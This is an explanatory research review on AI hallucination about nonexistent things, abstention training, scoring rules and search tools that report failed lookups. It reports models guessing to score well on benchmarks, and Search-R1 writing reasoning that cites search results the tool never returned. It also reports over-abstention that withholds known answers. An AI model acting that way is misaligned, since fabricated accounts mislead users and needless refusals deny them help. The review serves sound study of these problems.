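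The test weakens the assumption that a list of links is safer. One ChatGPT answer about a petition in Taiwan included a note that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Someone reading a results page would have had to recognize the outlets to know this. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that chatbots had also found him a debunking that existed only in Turkish.

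### The reply that poor links look poor

Defenders of the results page can answer that a reader who looks at a page of poor links can still see that they are poor. NPR's scoring doesn't account for this. NPR counted a page that listed only propaganda outlets as a failure, even though the list might have made an attentive reader doubtful. NPR's definition also leaves unclear how it would score a page with no relevant results, which is the case closest to an empty one.

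There is some evidence that people value being able to look at sources themselves. Several participants in *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use language models to deal with disinformation, preferred web search for checking facts because it let them see official sources and complete articles. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool during an experiment with chatbots, but some who trusted the chatbot accepted its answers without checking them or asked the same chatbot to confirm them.

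The reply depends on how many readers look and how well they judge what they see. Aslett and colleagues found that people with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in a false headline as their query. So the readers who most need the warning may get the worst pages and be least able to recognize them. Explicit banners could help these readers. Robertson and colleagues cite experiments in which such warnings generally improved people's judgment of poor results, but Google rarely showed any.

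### An experiment that could settle it

*CANDY* (2025), a study of Chinese misinformation, is the closest thing to a direct test. It used 140 questions to compare people who checked claims using the search engine Baidu and people who used the language model GPT-4o. The GPT-4o group was more accurate at every level of education. But none of the questions were about things that don't exist, so the study can't show what happens to readers when there is nothing to find.

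A better experiment would randomly assign people to a page of links, a page with an AI summary above the links, a chatbot with web search, or no tool at all. The page with a summary needs its own group because Google now displays generated answers most prominently, according to Axios' *The end of the internet's golden age* (2026). Everyone would judge the same mix of products: obscure real ones, invented ones with no web pages about them, invented ones with a few planted pages, and real ones that every reputable source advises against.

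Participants would rate how likely each product was to exist and say whether they would give it to a child. The researchers would save the pages and answers in advance so that everyone in a group saw the same thing. They would also record which links people opened and for how long. A second version would let people write their own queries, because Aslett and colleagues found that wording strongly affects the results.

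Suppose 30% of people using one tool believe an invented product is real, and 36% of people using another do. That gap is about the size of the effects in the first four Aslett studies. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 960 independent judgments per tool for each type of product, and more if each person judged several products.

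The critics would be right if the page of links lowered belief in invented products more than the chatbot did, without also lowering belief in real ones. If the chatbot did as well or better, the skeptics would be right that little was lost. The comparison must include obscure real products because a tool that made people doubt everything would score perfectly on the invented ones.

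## The view that models can be trained to say nothing exists

Critics and skeptics of generative search disagree about how often a results page warned anyone. Many AI researchers think a model can learn to give that warning itself. A parent who reads "I can find no product called Ulvexa" gets the same warning as from an empty page, stated more plainly. On this view, chatbots invent answers because developers train and test them in ways that reward guessing, and developers can change both the training and the tests.

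### Contests that accepted "no answer"

The idea is older than chatbots. From 2001, the question-answering contest at TREC, a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included questions that the document collection couldn't answer, for which the correct response was "NIL". In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, a reading test with more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph didn't answer. These unanswerable questions were worded like the answerable ones, so a system couldn't pick them out by style, and it earned full credit for leaving them blank.

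In both contests, "no answer" could be a correct answer, and the organizers could check it by searching a fixed collection or a single paragraph. Nobody has a comparable source for checking that something doesn't exist anywhere.

When a language model answers from memory, whether it should decline a question depends on what that particular model knows. Developers using refusal-aware tuning, or R-Tuning, try to find this out in advance by asking the model the training questions. They replace the answer with "I don't know" wherever the model's responses are unreliable, then train it to imitate the new answers.

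*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small Llama model to say "I don't know". On questions like those in its training data, wrong answers fell from 55% to 18%, but correct answers also fell, from 39% to 25%. On multiple-choice science questions, the original model got 82% right. The tuned model got 10% right and declined 88%, so it had not learned when to decline. One likely reason is that the labels record what the model knew before training and are not updated as training changes what it knows.

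### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation for the guessing. It attributes the problem partly to each of the two main stages of building a model.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Suppose this text contains no falsehoods. It mentions Einstein's birthday many times, so the model learns the date. It never mentions the birthday of some less famous person, and no pattern in the text would let the model infer it. But the model has learned that a date usually follows the words "was born on", so it supplies one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

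To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing statements with a simpler task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the statements in this imaginary test are true ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement a high enough probability. They prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

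Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of statements it misjudges in the "is it valid?" test. $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for birthdays. $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model can do no better than chance at judging statements about a certain kind of fact, it misjudges half of them, and the formula implies that nearly everything it writes about such facts is wrong.

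The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how often a pretrained model will get facts wrong. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

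The second stage, post-training, is supposed to correct such errors, and the formula allows for this. A model can avoid them by declining to answer, which increases $\delta$. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

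However, developers mostly choose between models by accuracy, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 1% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.01 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same in four older benchmarks.

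*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), gives an example from OpenAI's own products. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, with 20.6% of questions right against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it declined most of the rest.

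Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search doesn't produce a confident answer. If a model searches for Ulvexa and finds nothing, it scores no worse for inventing a dose than for admitting that the search came up empty.

### A scoring rule that makes abstaining pay

Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the price in the question. The test-setter picks a confidence threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model that is right with probability $p$ can then expect

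$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (This is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper.) At 60% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$, so it should decline. At 90% confidence, the expected score is $0.9 - 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. If $t$ is zero, there is no penalty and the rule is the same as ordinary accuracy.

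In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether such a rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple fix for hallucination, in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers are inconsistent. They applied it to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, for example from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix raised every model's score at every penalty tested.

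The models were also overconfident in the same experiment. Even when told that abstaining would earn the credit implied by a threshold of 0.75 or 0.9, all four answered so many questions wrongly that, without the fix, they scored below zero, worse than a program that declined every question would have.

### Objections to the scoring rule

Someone has to choose the threshold. A parent asking about a child's supplement would presumably want a high one, and someone curious about an acronym might accept a low one. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, and that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use in this respect. A model could learn to obey announced penalties perfectly and still misjudge the stakes when nobody announces them. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining is crude. For example, "I can't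 find it, but check the spelling" is useful to the parent but doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories.

In an essay on ScienceAlert, Wei Xing objects that incentives outside the tests matter more. Users want confident answers to any question, Xing argues, and deciding whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of both, but guessing would still cost less. If this is right, a company could adopt the new scoring in its published tests and still sell a chatbot that guesses. But the claim about users is a prediction, and some companies have already released models that decline often, as GPT-5-mini did on SimpleQA.

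There is also evidence that models don't respond to announced penalties in the way that would maximize their score. *I-CALM* (2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, and deducted 1 point for a wrong answer. About 42% of the answers it gave were false. Raising the penalty to 100 points should have made it answer only when more than 99% sure, but the false share stayed at about 42%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the false share to 28.5%, although with that reward the model should not have answered at all. Kalai and colleagues had mostly described their rule as a reward for abstaining, and they found that models abstained more as the reward rose. In a small check, they found that penalties worked about as well, which partly conflicts with the *I-CALM* result.

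Both experiments only described the scores to models that had already been trained. Using the scores to train a model is a stronger intervention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

### Training a search agent to abstain

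The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have used it to teach models to search, usually rewarding only correct final answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) adds a reward for abstaining that depends on how well the model can do on each question. The method is called Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or AWA-RL.

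They first run a version of the model that never abstains on every training question and record how often it is right. Call this share $p$, with a minimum of 0.05. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$, the "courage" factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A lower $\gamma$ makes abstaining less attractive. With $\gamma = 0.2$, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, 0.21 at 30%, and 0.02 at 90%. Answering is worth $p$ on average, so it pays once the model's chance of being right exceeds about 25%.

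The reward for abstaining also changes during training. It falls, and can become a penalty, if the model abstains more often across a batch of questions than the recorded success rates imply, and it rises if the model abstains too rarely.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to search a copy of Wikipedia and answer questions that require combining several facts. They compared AWA-RL with adding example refusals to the data that the model imitates, adding unanswerable questions to reinforcement learning, and giving a fixed reward for abstaining. The table gives results per 1,000 questions. Their combined score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, where precision is the share of given answers that were correct. The numbers of wrong answers and the last column are calculated from their figures, and the last column applies the penalty of 3 from Kalai and colleagues'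 rule.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Precision | Combined score | Average points, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 552 | 12 | 436 | 56% | 0.556 | −0.76 |
| Imitation, 10% refusals | 525 | 109 | 366 | 59% | 0.555 | −0.57 |
| 30% unanswerable questions | 557 | 18 | 425 | 57% | 0.562 | −0.72 |
| Fixed reward of 0.4 | 469 | 338 | 193 | 71% | 0.561 | −0.11 |
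| Fixed reward of 0.8 | 426 | 441 | 133 | 75% | 0.540 | +0.03 |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 529 | 192 | 279 | 66% | 0.585 | −0.31 |
| AWA-RL, courage 1 | 458 | 383 | 159 | 74% | 0.561 | −0.02 |

At the best setting, AWA-RL raised precision by 10.3 percentage points and the combined score by 2.9 points over training with no reward for abstaining, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The model abstained on 180 more questions per 1,000, which removed 157 wrong answers and 23 correct ones, a good exchange for most users.

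Whether it is the best trade-off depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The combined score penalizes errors lightly and favors the version of AWA-RL that still answers 279 questions wrongly. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, that version scores worse than declining every question, and the fixed reward of 0.8, which Zhang and colleagues consider crude, scores slightly higher than every other row. A parent asking about a supplement might prefer a model trained with the fixed reward.

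Another danger of a fixed reward is that the model may learn to decline almost every question. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the initial imitation stage, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining produced a model that declined 99.9% of questions. Early in training, such a model gets little right, so abstaining scores better than almost any answer it tries. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap", and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) notes that several other groups have had similar problems.

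### Whether the training carries over to new subjects

A parent may ask about anything, so training a model to abstain is useful only if the behavior carries over to questions outside the training data. Two methods from 2026 were tested for this.

KARL, a training method from Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University, updates its estimate of which questions the model can answer as training proceeds. The model makes several attempts at each question. If any attempt is correct, training rewards the correct ones and penalizes errors and abstentions. If none is correct, it rewards abstaining. To keep the model from learning to abstain too often, an early stage scores answers on part of the data for accuracy alone.

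Gao and colleagues trained the Llama model on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and tested it on general trivia, biomedical questions and multiple-choice science questions as well. Each cell below gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly, followed by the percentage it answered wrongly. It declined to answer the rest.

| Test | Before training | Trained for accuracy only | KARL |
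|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 38.7 / 55.3 | 56.3 / 43.7 | 42.7 / 16.7 |
| Trivia | 71.6 / 27.1 | 76.8 / 23.2 | 67.9 / 8.6 |
| Biomedical | 55.8 / 43.9 | 66.0 / 34.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 |
| Multiple-choice science | 81.7 / 18.0 | 82.4 / 17.6 | 80.0 / 10.9 |

The habit carried over to the biomedical questions, which KARL had not trained on. Wrong answers there fell by more than three-quarters, and the model didn't collapse into refusing science questions as it had after R-Tuning. Gao and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained, which is fair compared with the untrained model, but the same effort spent on accuracy alone would have made it about 14 points higher on Natural Questions and 8 points higher on the biomedical set.

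The second method made a longer jump, from mathematics to everything else. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, first explain why a model rarely escapes the abstention trap. As the share of abstentions approaches 100%, the signal that could push the model back towards answering shrinks to almost nothing. Their method, GracefulRL, has the model maximize

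$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

where $p_S$ is its chance of success, $p_E$ its chance of error, and $c$ the weight on avoiding errors. The logarithm of $p_S$ falls without limit as success becomes impossible, so a model that abstains on everything still gets a strong push to try.

Arora and colleagues trained a small Qwen model only on mathematics problems, each ending with an instruction that set the level of caution. On problems from AIME, a hard American competition, the most cautious instruction cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. They then tested the same model on AbstentionBench, a collection of mostly non-mathematical questions, many of which a model should decline. Its score for declining the right ones rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one, while an ordinary chat model of the same size scored 0.590.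 They call this "hints of generalization", which seems right because the model did worse than the ordinary one under the bolder instruction.

*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to abstain on questions about dates and sequences of events, but found that the ability was hard to extend to other domains. All of these experiments used small models, and the ability may transfer better or worse in larger ones.

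### Not knowing, and knowing that there is nothing

The methods above mostly teach models to give warnings like "I don't know whether Ulvexa is safe", which could apply to any obscure medicine, rather than the different warning that "there is no such product as Ulvexa". Zhang and colleagues trained AWA-RL only on questions that had answers, and they removed any that the model failed on every attempt, because those contribute little to learning. The model therefore learned to abstain on questions that it sometimes gets right, and it had no practice with unanswerable ones. When it abstains, it outputs "not enough information". Arora and colleagues print reasoning from their mathematics model that also concerns the model's own limits, such as "I'm not confident in solving this problem at this moment."

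This affects how much an abstention should worry the parent. On test questions that all had answers, AWA-RL's best version abstained 19% of the time. If it abstained equally often on real supplements, and always on invented ones, an undecided parent who saw an abstention would put the chance that Ulvexa is real at about 16%, compared with 3% after an empty results page in the earlier illustration. Questions about whether a product exists are probably easier than questions that combine several facts, so the abstention rate for real supplements could be lower. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may produce more refusals on subjects that models know poorly, such as minority cultures, and the same could happen with a small firm's genuine supplement.

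Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, "no such product exists" would count as an answer. It would earn one point if true and lose three if false, so a model should give it only when sufficiently sure. To train that judgment, developers need to mix questions about things they know don't exist with questions about obscure real things. The closest attempt in these experiments is a comparison model that Zhang and colleagues trained on a set of questions, 30% of which were unanswerable. It abstained on only 1.8% of the test, which they interpreted as overconfidence. But the test questions had answers, so a low rate could equally be a good sign, and the reported averages don't show how the model handled unanswerable questions.

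Some commercial models do reject invented names, whatever training produced the ability. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up microbial species and told them that they could answer "NA" for any they didn't know. They answered "NA" 66% of the time. GPT-5-nano rejected 99.5% of the names, and a small Llama model rejected 8%. The best results are impressive because the names were plausible and the field is specialized. However, the prompt made rejection easy, and "NA" could mean either that the model didn't know the species or that the species didn't exist.

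Training may have limits for a model that relies on memory alone. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat remembering facts as a membership test, in which the model decides whether a statement is in the set of true ones. They prove that when facts are rare among plausible statements and memory is limited, the most efficient strategy is to be highly confident about some false statements, even with perfect data and ideal training. This result is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' example of a database that never hallucinates, because the database answers only a fixed list of questions and has room to store all the answers exactly. A model with a search tool could also look up a name in an index instead of relying on memory, provided the tool reports when the name isn't there.

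## The view that the search tool should report when it finds nothing

A model with a search tool can warn the parent about Ulvexa only if it notices that its search has failed, and most search tools give no sign of that. Supporters of this view would have the tool return a short message instead of passages, saying that it found nothing suitable. The idea appeals to companies that build products on models they can't retrain. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that such a company usually has to take both the model and the search engine as they are, but controls what passes between them.

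### Failed searches that look like successful ones

Top-k retrieval always returns passages, so the model has to work out from the text whether any of them answers the question. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the answers to a set of questions from a search index, 65% of the wrong answers models then gave copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, measured how much it helps to label a failure as a failure. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts held only in fictional company databases, such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. When the database returned an error status, the model never presented a made-up value or a false excuse as true. When the status was "ok" but the value was blacked out, it did so 45% of the time. The rate was 8% when the database returned its version of an empty results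 page, an "ok" status with no data and typically a note that the query had found no rows.

Visible failures also become more informative as they add up. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula for an agent, meaning a model that decides for itself when to search and when to stop. Let $p$ be the chance that the records contain the information, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

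$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the index holds a page on Ulvexa, and each search has a 70% chance of finding that page if it is there. The first search then has a 35% chance of success. After one failure, the next search's chance drops to 16%, and after two it drops to 6%, so the agent has good reason to stop and report that it found nothing. This calculation assumes that the agent can see each failure, but top-k retrieval hides failures. It also assumes that the searches are independent, and three rewordings of the same query may all fail for the same reason.

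### Whether search makes models abstain less

The main evidence that ordinary search tools weaken the warning comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, by a team at Apple and Duke University led by Roy Xie. The team matched 594 unanswerable questions with 594 answerable ones of similar meaning and length. Some of the unanswerable questions asked about things nobody knows ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some had a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some left out necessary details ("What is the capital of Georgia?"). The team tested nine models on all 1,188 questions, with and without a search tool that returned three Wikipedia passages per search.

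Xie and colleagues report that search raised accuracy on the answerable questions by an average of 24.0% in relative terms and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Accuracy rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, and abstention fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models lost 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, gained half a point. For most of the models, search improved accuracy much more than it reduced correct abstention.

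Searching can lead a model to answer a question it should decline. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search replied that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian water dragon and the Chinese water dragon, which are lizards that might instead eat the rat. As the limit on o4-mini's searches rose from 0 to 19, the share of unanswerable questions it declined to answer fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, while its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches.

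The content of the passages made a larger difference. Six models abstained on 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when every retrieved document gave a reason not to answer, and on 16% to 20% when none did. This is only a correlation, since a question that brings up pages about a famous unsolved problem may also be easier to recognize as unanswerable. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions gave a reason not to answer, because encyclopedias mostly record what people know. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents per question explaining why the information was unavailable, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the tool seldom ranked them among its top three. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised abstention by 10 points.

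In *PHANTOMBENCH*, a test of how models respond to invented terms, Jung and Gonen (2026) note that web search often helps commercial chatbots abstain on such terms, probably because the search returns zero matches. They didn't measure this effect, which seems to contradict the findings above but is compatible with Xie and colleagues' results. Xie and colleagues' main tool compared meanings and always returned three passages, so it could never return zero matches. Their questions also used familiar words, such as "tiger" and "egg", for which any search engine will find pages. When they replaced the Wikipedia tool with live web search, average abstention across six models fell from 50.2% to 46.5%. Live search probably helps when the query contains a name that appears nowhere, such as Ulvexa before the hoaxer published anything, but much less when the words are common and only their combination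 is wrong.

Jung and Gonen also explain why web search doesn't solve the problem. A search for a rare but real term may return a few pages, and the model may still hallucinate. In languages other than English, a search may find so little about real things that models abstain too often. Some organizations, such as those in health care and national security, may not allow a model to search the web at all.

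Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) challenge Xie and colleagues more directly in *DeclineCraft*. They asked 27 models 300 questions about features added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025, and gave them a search tool whose copy of the game's wiki ended that month. Thirteen of the models could run with or without extended reasoning, which made 40 configurations. In 38 of them, the model was significantly more likely to admit that it lacked the answer after a single search that returned five passages than with no search. Allowing up to two more rounds of searching made such admissions significantly less common than after one search in 30 of the 40 configurations, and the average admission rate was then 46.4%.

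The difference between the two studies can be explained by where the clue to the problem lies. In the question about tigers' eggs, the flaw is in the question itself, and passages about tigers can only distract from it. A question about copper horse armor in Minecraft looks normal, so a model without search may guess. The retrieved passages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, and a careful reader notices that copper is missing. A question about Ulvexa's dose is closer to the Minecraft case. In both studies, though, extra searching reduced abstention.

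Thakur and colleagues counted it as an error when a model replied that copper horse armor didn't exist. It does exist, but the wiki copy was too old to mention it. A search tool should therefore report only that it found nothing in its index, because an empty result doesn't prove that the thing doesn't exist.

### An experiment with a tool that reports its misses

Chandradevan and colleagues tested the proposed change. Their tool was a keyword search over 21 million Wikipedia passages. They chose 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two different articles. They ran each question in two versions. In the answerable version, the index was intact. In the unanswerable version, the tool hid every passage from the articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer. A check of all 266,969 passages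 that the agents saw in the unanswerable runs found none with the answer.

"Unanswerable" here means only that the index lacked the answer. Every question was about something real, and a model could still give the right answer from its training.

On the unanswerable versions, the tool returned either its usual passages or one of five alternatives. Its description never mentioned that it might return anything else. In the main test, it returned the alternative for every unanswerable search and for no answerable one, which no real tool could do. The table gives average abstention over both sets of questions for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, two open models, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one.

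| What the tool returned | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| The usual irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| The same passages below a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare code for "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code, with an explanation that it found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| The explanation, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The empty list, which an old keyword engine would have returned, worked nearly as well as the explanation. The warning above the passages, which resembles Google's low-relevance banner in form and placement, had almost no effect. For these models, removing the passages mattered far more than what the message said, which fits the finding that most wrong answers copied something from a passage. The experiment didn't test people, who may react differently to a banner.

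With the explanation, the three agents' wrong answers fell from an average of 64.5% to 10.5%. Results differed widely between agents, and three other agents barely changed. Each cell below gives the percentage with the usual passages, then with the explanation.

| Agent | Abstained, Natural Questions | Wrong, Natural Questions | Abstained, HotpotQA | Wrong, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2 → 90.7 | 79.0 → 7.4 | 12.3 → 97.3 | 84.3 → 2.3 |
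| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 → 99.6 | 69.6 → 0.4 | 41.3 → 100.0 | 55.0 → 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 → 34.2 | 50.6 → 37.4 | 40.7 → 80.3 | 48.7 → 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 → 1.6 | 35.0 → 35.4 | 2.3 → 4.0 | 47.7 → 45.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 → 2.7 | 52.9 → 46.3 | 2.0 → 4.7 | 49.7 → 47.0 |
| Search-R1 | 0.0 → 0.8 | 94.2 → 92.6 | 0.0 → 0.7 | 97.0 → 95.0 |

Haiku still answered most of the Natural Questions items until the message also suggested answering "unknown", which raised its abstention on those items to 69.6%. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried leaving the tool unchanged and adding a standing instruction for the agents to answer "unknown" if the search results held no supporting evidence. That raised average abstention for the two Qwen models and Haiku from 24.4% to only 32.3%, probably because the agents still received the passages and took them for evidence.

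### Agents that answered anyway

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an open model of the same name to run searches while it reasons. The reward depended only on whether the final answer exactly matched the known one, so answering "unknown" was never rewarded. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for models' guessing.

When the tool reported finding nothing, Search-R1 searched more often but still gave an answer. In 72% of the resulting wrong answers, its written reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. For example, after four consecutive reports of no results, it wrote that it had found that Polonius was the father of Laertes. This is true in *Hamlet*, but the tool had returned nothing about either character. A user who reads such reasoning to check an answer would be misled about where the answer came from.

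The training may not be the whole explanation, but the difference in instructions can't explain much. The other agents' instructions offered "unknown" as a possible final answer, while Search-R1 ran with its original instructions, which don't. Yet even when the tool's message suggested "unknown", Search-R1 abstained on only 5% of the Natural Questions items and 4% of the HotpotQA ones.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which are larger and know much more, mostly answered from memory. After the tool reported a miss, they were right 39% of the time and wrong 43% of the time, averaged over both models and both sets of questions. Most of the remaining runs ended with no answer.

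Whether this counts as failure depends on what the user needs. If the index lacks the page on a well-known novel, a model that remembers the author helps the user more by naming them than by answering "unknown". The scoring also matched text strings, so it marked some correct answers wrong. But the message hardly changed the models' behavior, since they were right from memory 37% of the time without it. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, 39 right and 43 wrong answers would score about −90, while declining all 100 questions would score zero. With a penalty of 1 point, the models would still score slightly below zero.

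A better reply would state that the search found nothing, then give what the model remembers and how sure it is. The test left little room for this because final answers had to be a few words long. Across all the agents, only about 1% of the wrong answers that Chandradevan and colleagues counted were hedged.

Pushing these models to abstain can also backfire. The added standing instruction raised Opus 5.5's abstention rate on Natural Questions from 0.4% to 21.4%. Its correct answers from memory fell by 19 percentage points and its wrong ones by only 2, so it mostly withheld answers it knew. Sonnet 5.5 did slightly better, with correct answers falling by 4 points and wrong ones by 5.

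Neither result shows what the two models would do about Ulvexa. The product doesn't exist, so any dose they gave from memory would be a hallucination. They might detect that they have no information about it and decline to answer, but the experiment included no invented things.

Another study suggests that agents can recognize a failed search and still not act on it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced agents' search results with paragraphs about unrelated subjects and asked after each search whether the result was useful. The agents called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B kept searching on 291 of 292 questions. Showing three small models a running count of their own "useless" verdicts didn't cause them to stop.

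The remedy that worked for every model was to have the software running the agent remove the option to search after five useless results in a row. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered 114 of them correctly when forced to, although it had answered only one without the intervention. The study's aim was to make agents answer from what they knew, whereas a parent asking about Ulvexa needs to be told that the search found nothing. The software could also require the agent to report this. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" for each retrieval before answering, and this single instruction cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87%.

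### How a tool could detect its own miss

A database can report an error because it can detect a failed lookup. A search tool that ranks passages by similarity can't detect that an answer is missing, so in real use it needs a separate detector. Chandradevan and colleagues' tool was always right only because they had removed the answers themselves.

A search tool can easily detect an invented word such as "ulvexa" by checking an inverted index, which shows at once whether any document contains it. A tool that searches by meaning could run this check alongside its usual search. Jung and Gonen used a similar check, treating a term as nonexistent if an exact search of a huge text collection didn't find it. The check is much less useful for a phrase like "Jevin's theory of social echoes", because most reasonable queries of that length also match no document word for word. It also stops working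 once a hoaxer has published a single page containing the term.

Query performance prediction takes little computation and works on any query. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (2026) uses it to predict whether the returned passages contain the answer, so that the system can answer, abstain or pass the question on. The method relies on the pattern of match scores, not the text of the passages. Suppose a search for aspirin doses returns passages that score 31, 18, 17, 17 and 16, and a search for Ulvexa returns passages that score 12, 12, 11, 11 and 11. No score in the second list stands out as 31 does in the first, which suggests that the Ulvexa search missed. Chandradevan and colleagues combined 14 such measurements into a single probability, using 1,461 earlier searches with known outcomes. They set the cut-off so that no more than 5% of a separate set of answerable questions would trigger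 a false report of a miss.

Scores can be poor evidence when the questions are hard. *The Magnitude Mirage* (2026) tested several score patterns from keyword search on questions that require reasoning to match with the right document. Given one question that the system answered correctly and one that it didn't, the patterns ranked the pair correctly 57% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes how, when a question needs two passages, the search often finds only one, so the top score can be high even though the answer is missing.

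Relevance scoring takes more computation because a second model reads the query together with each passage and rates how well they match. It can detect when a passage has all the right words but is about something else. But a relevant passage may not contain the answer. For example, a page on the safety of children's supplements is relevant to a question about Ulvexa but may not answer it. A language model can be used to apply a stricter standard. Chandradevan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to reject passages that were merely on topic, and the tool reported a miss if none remained.

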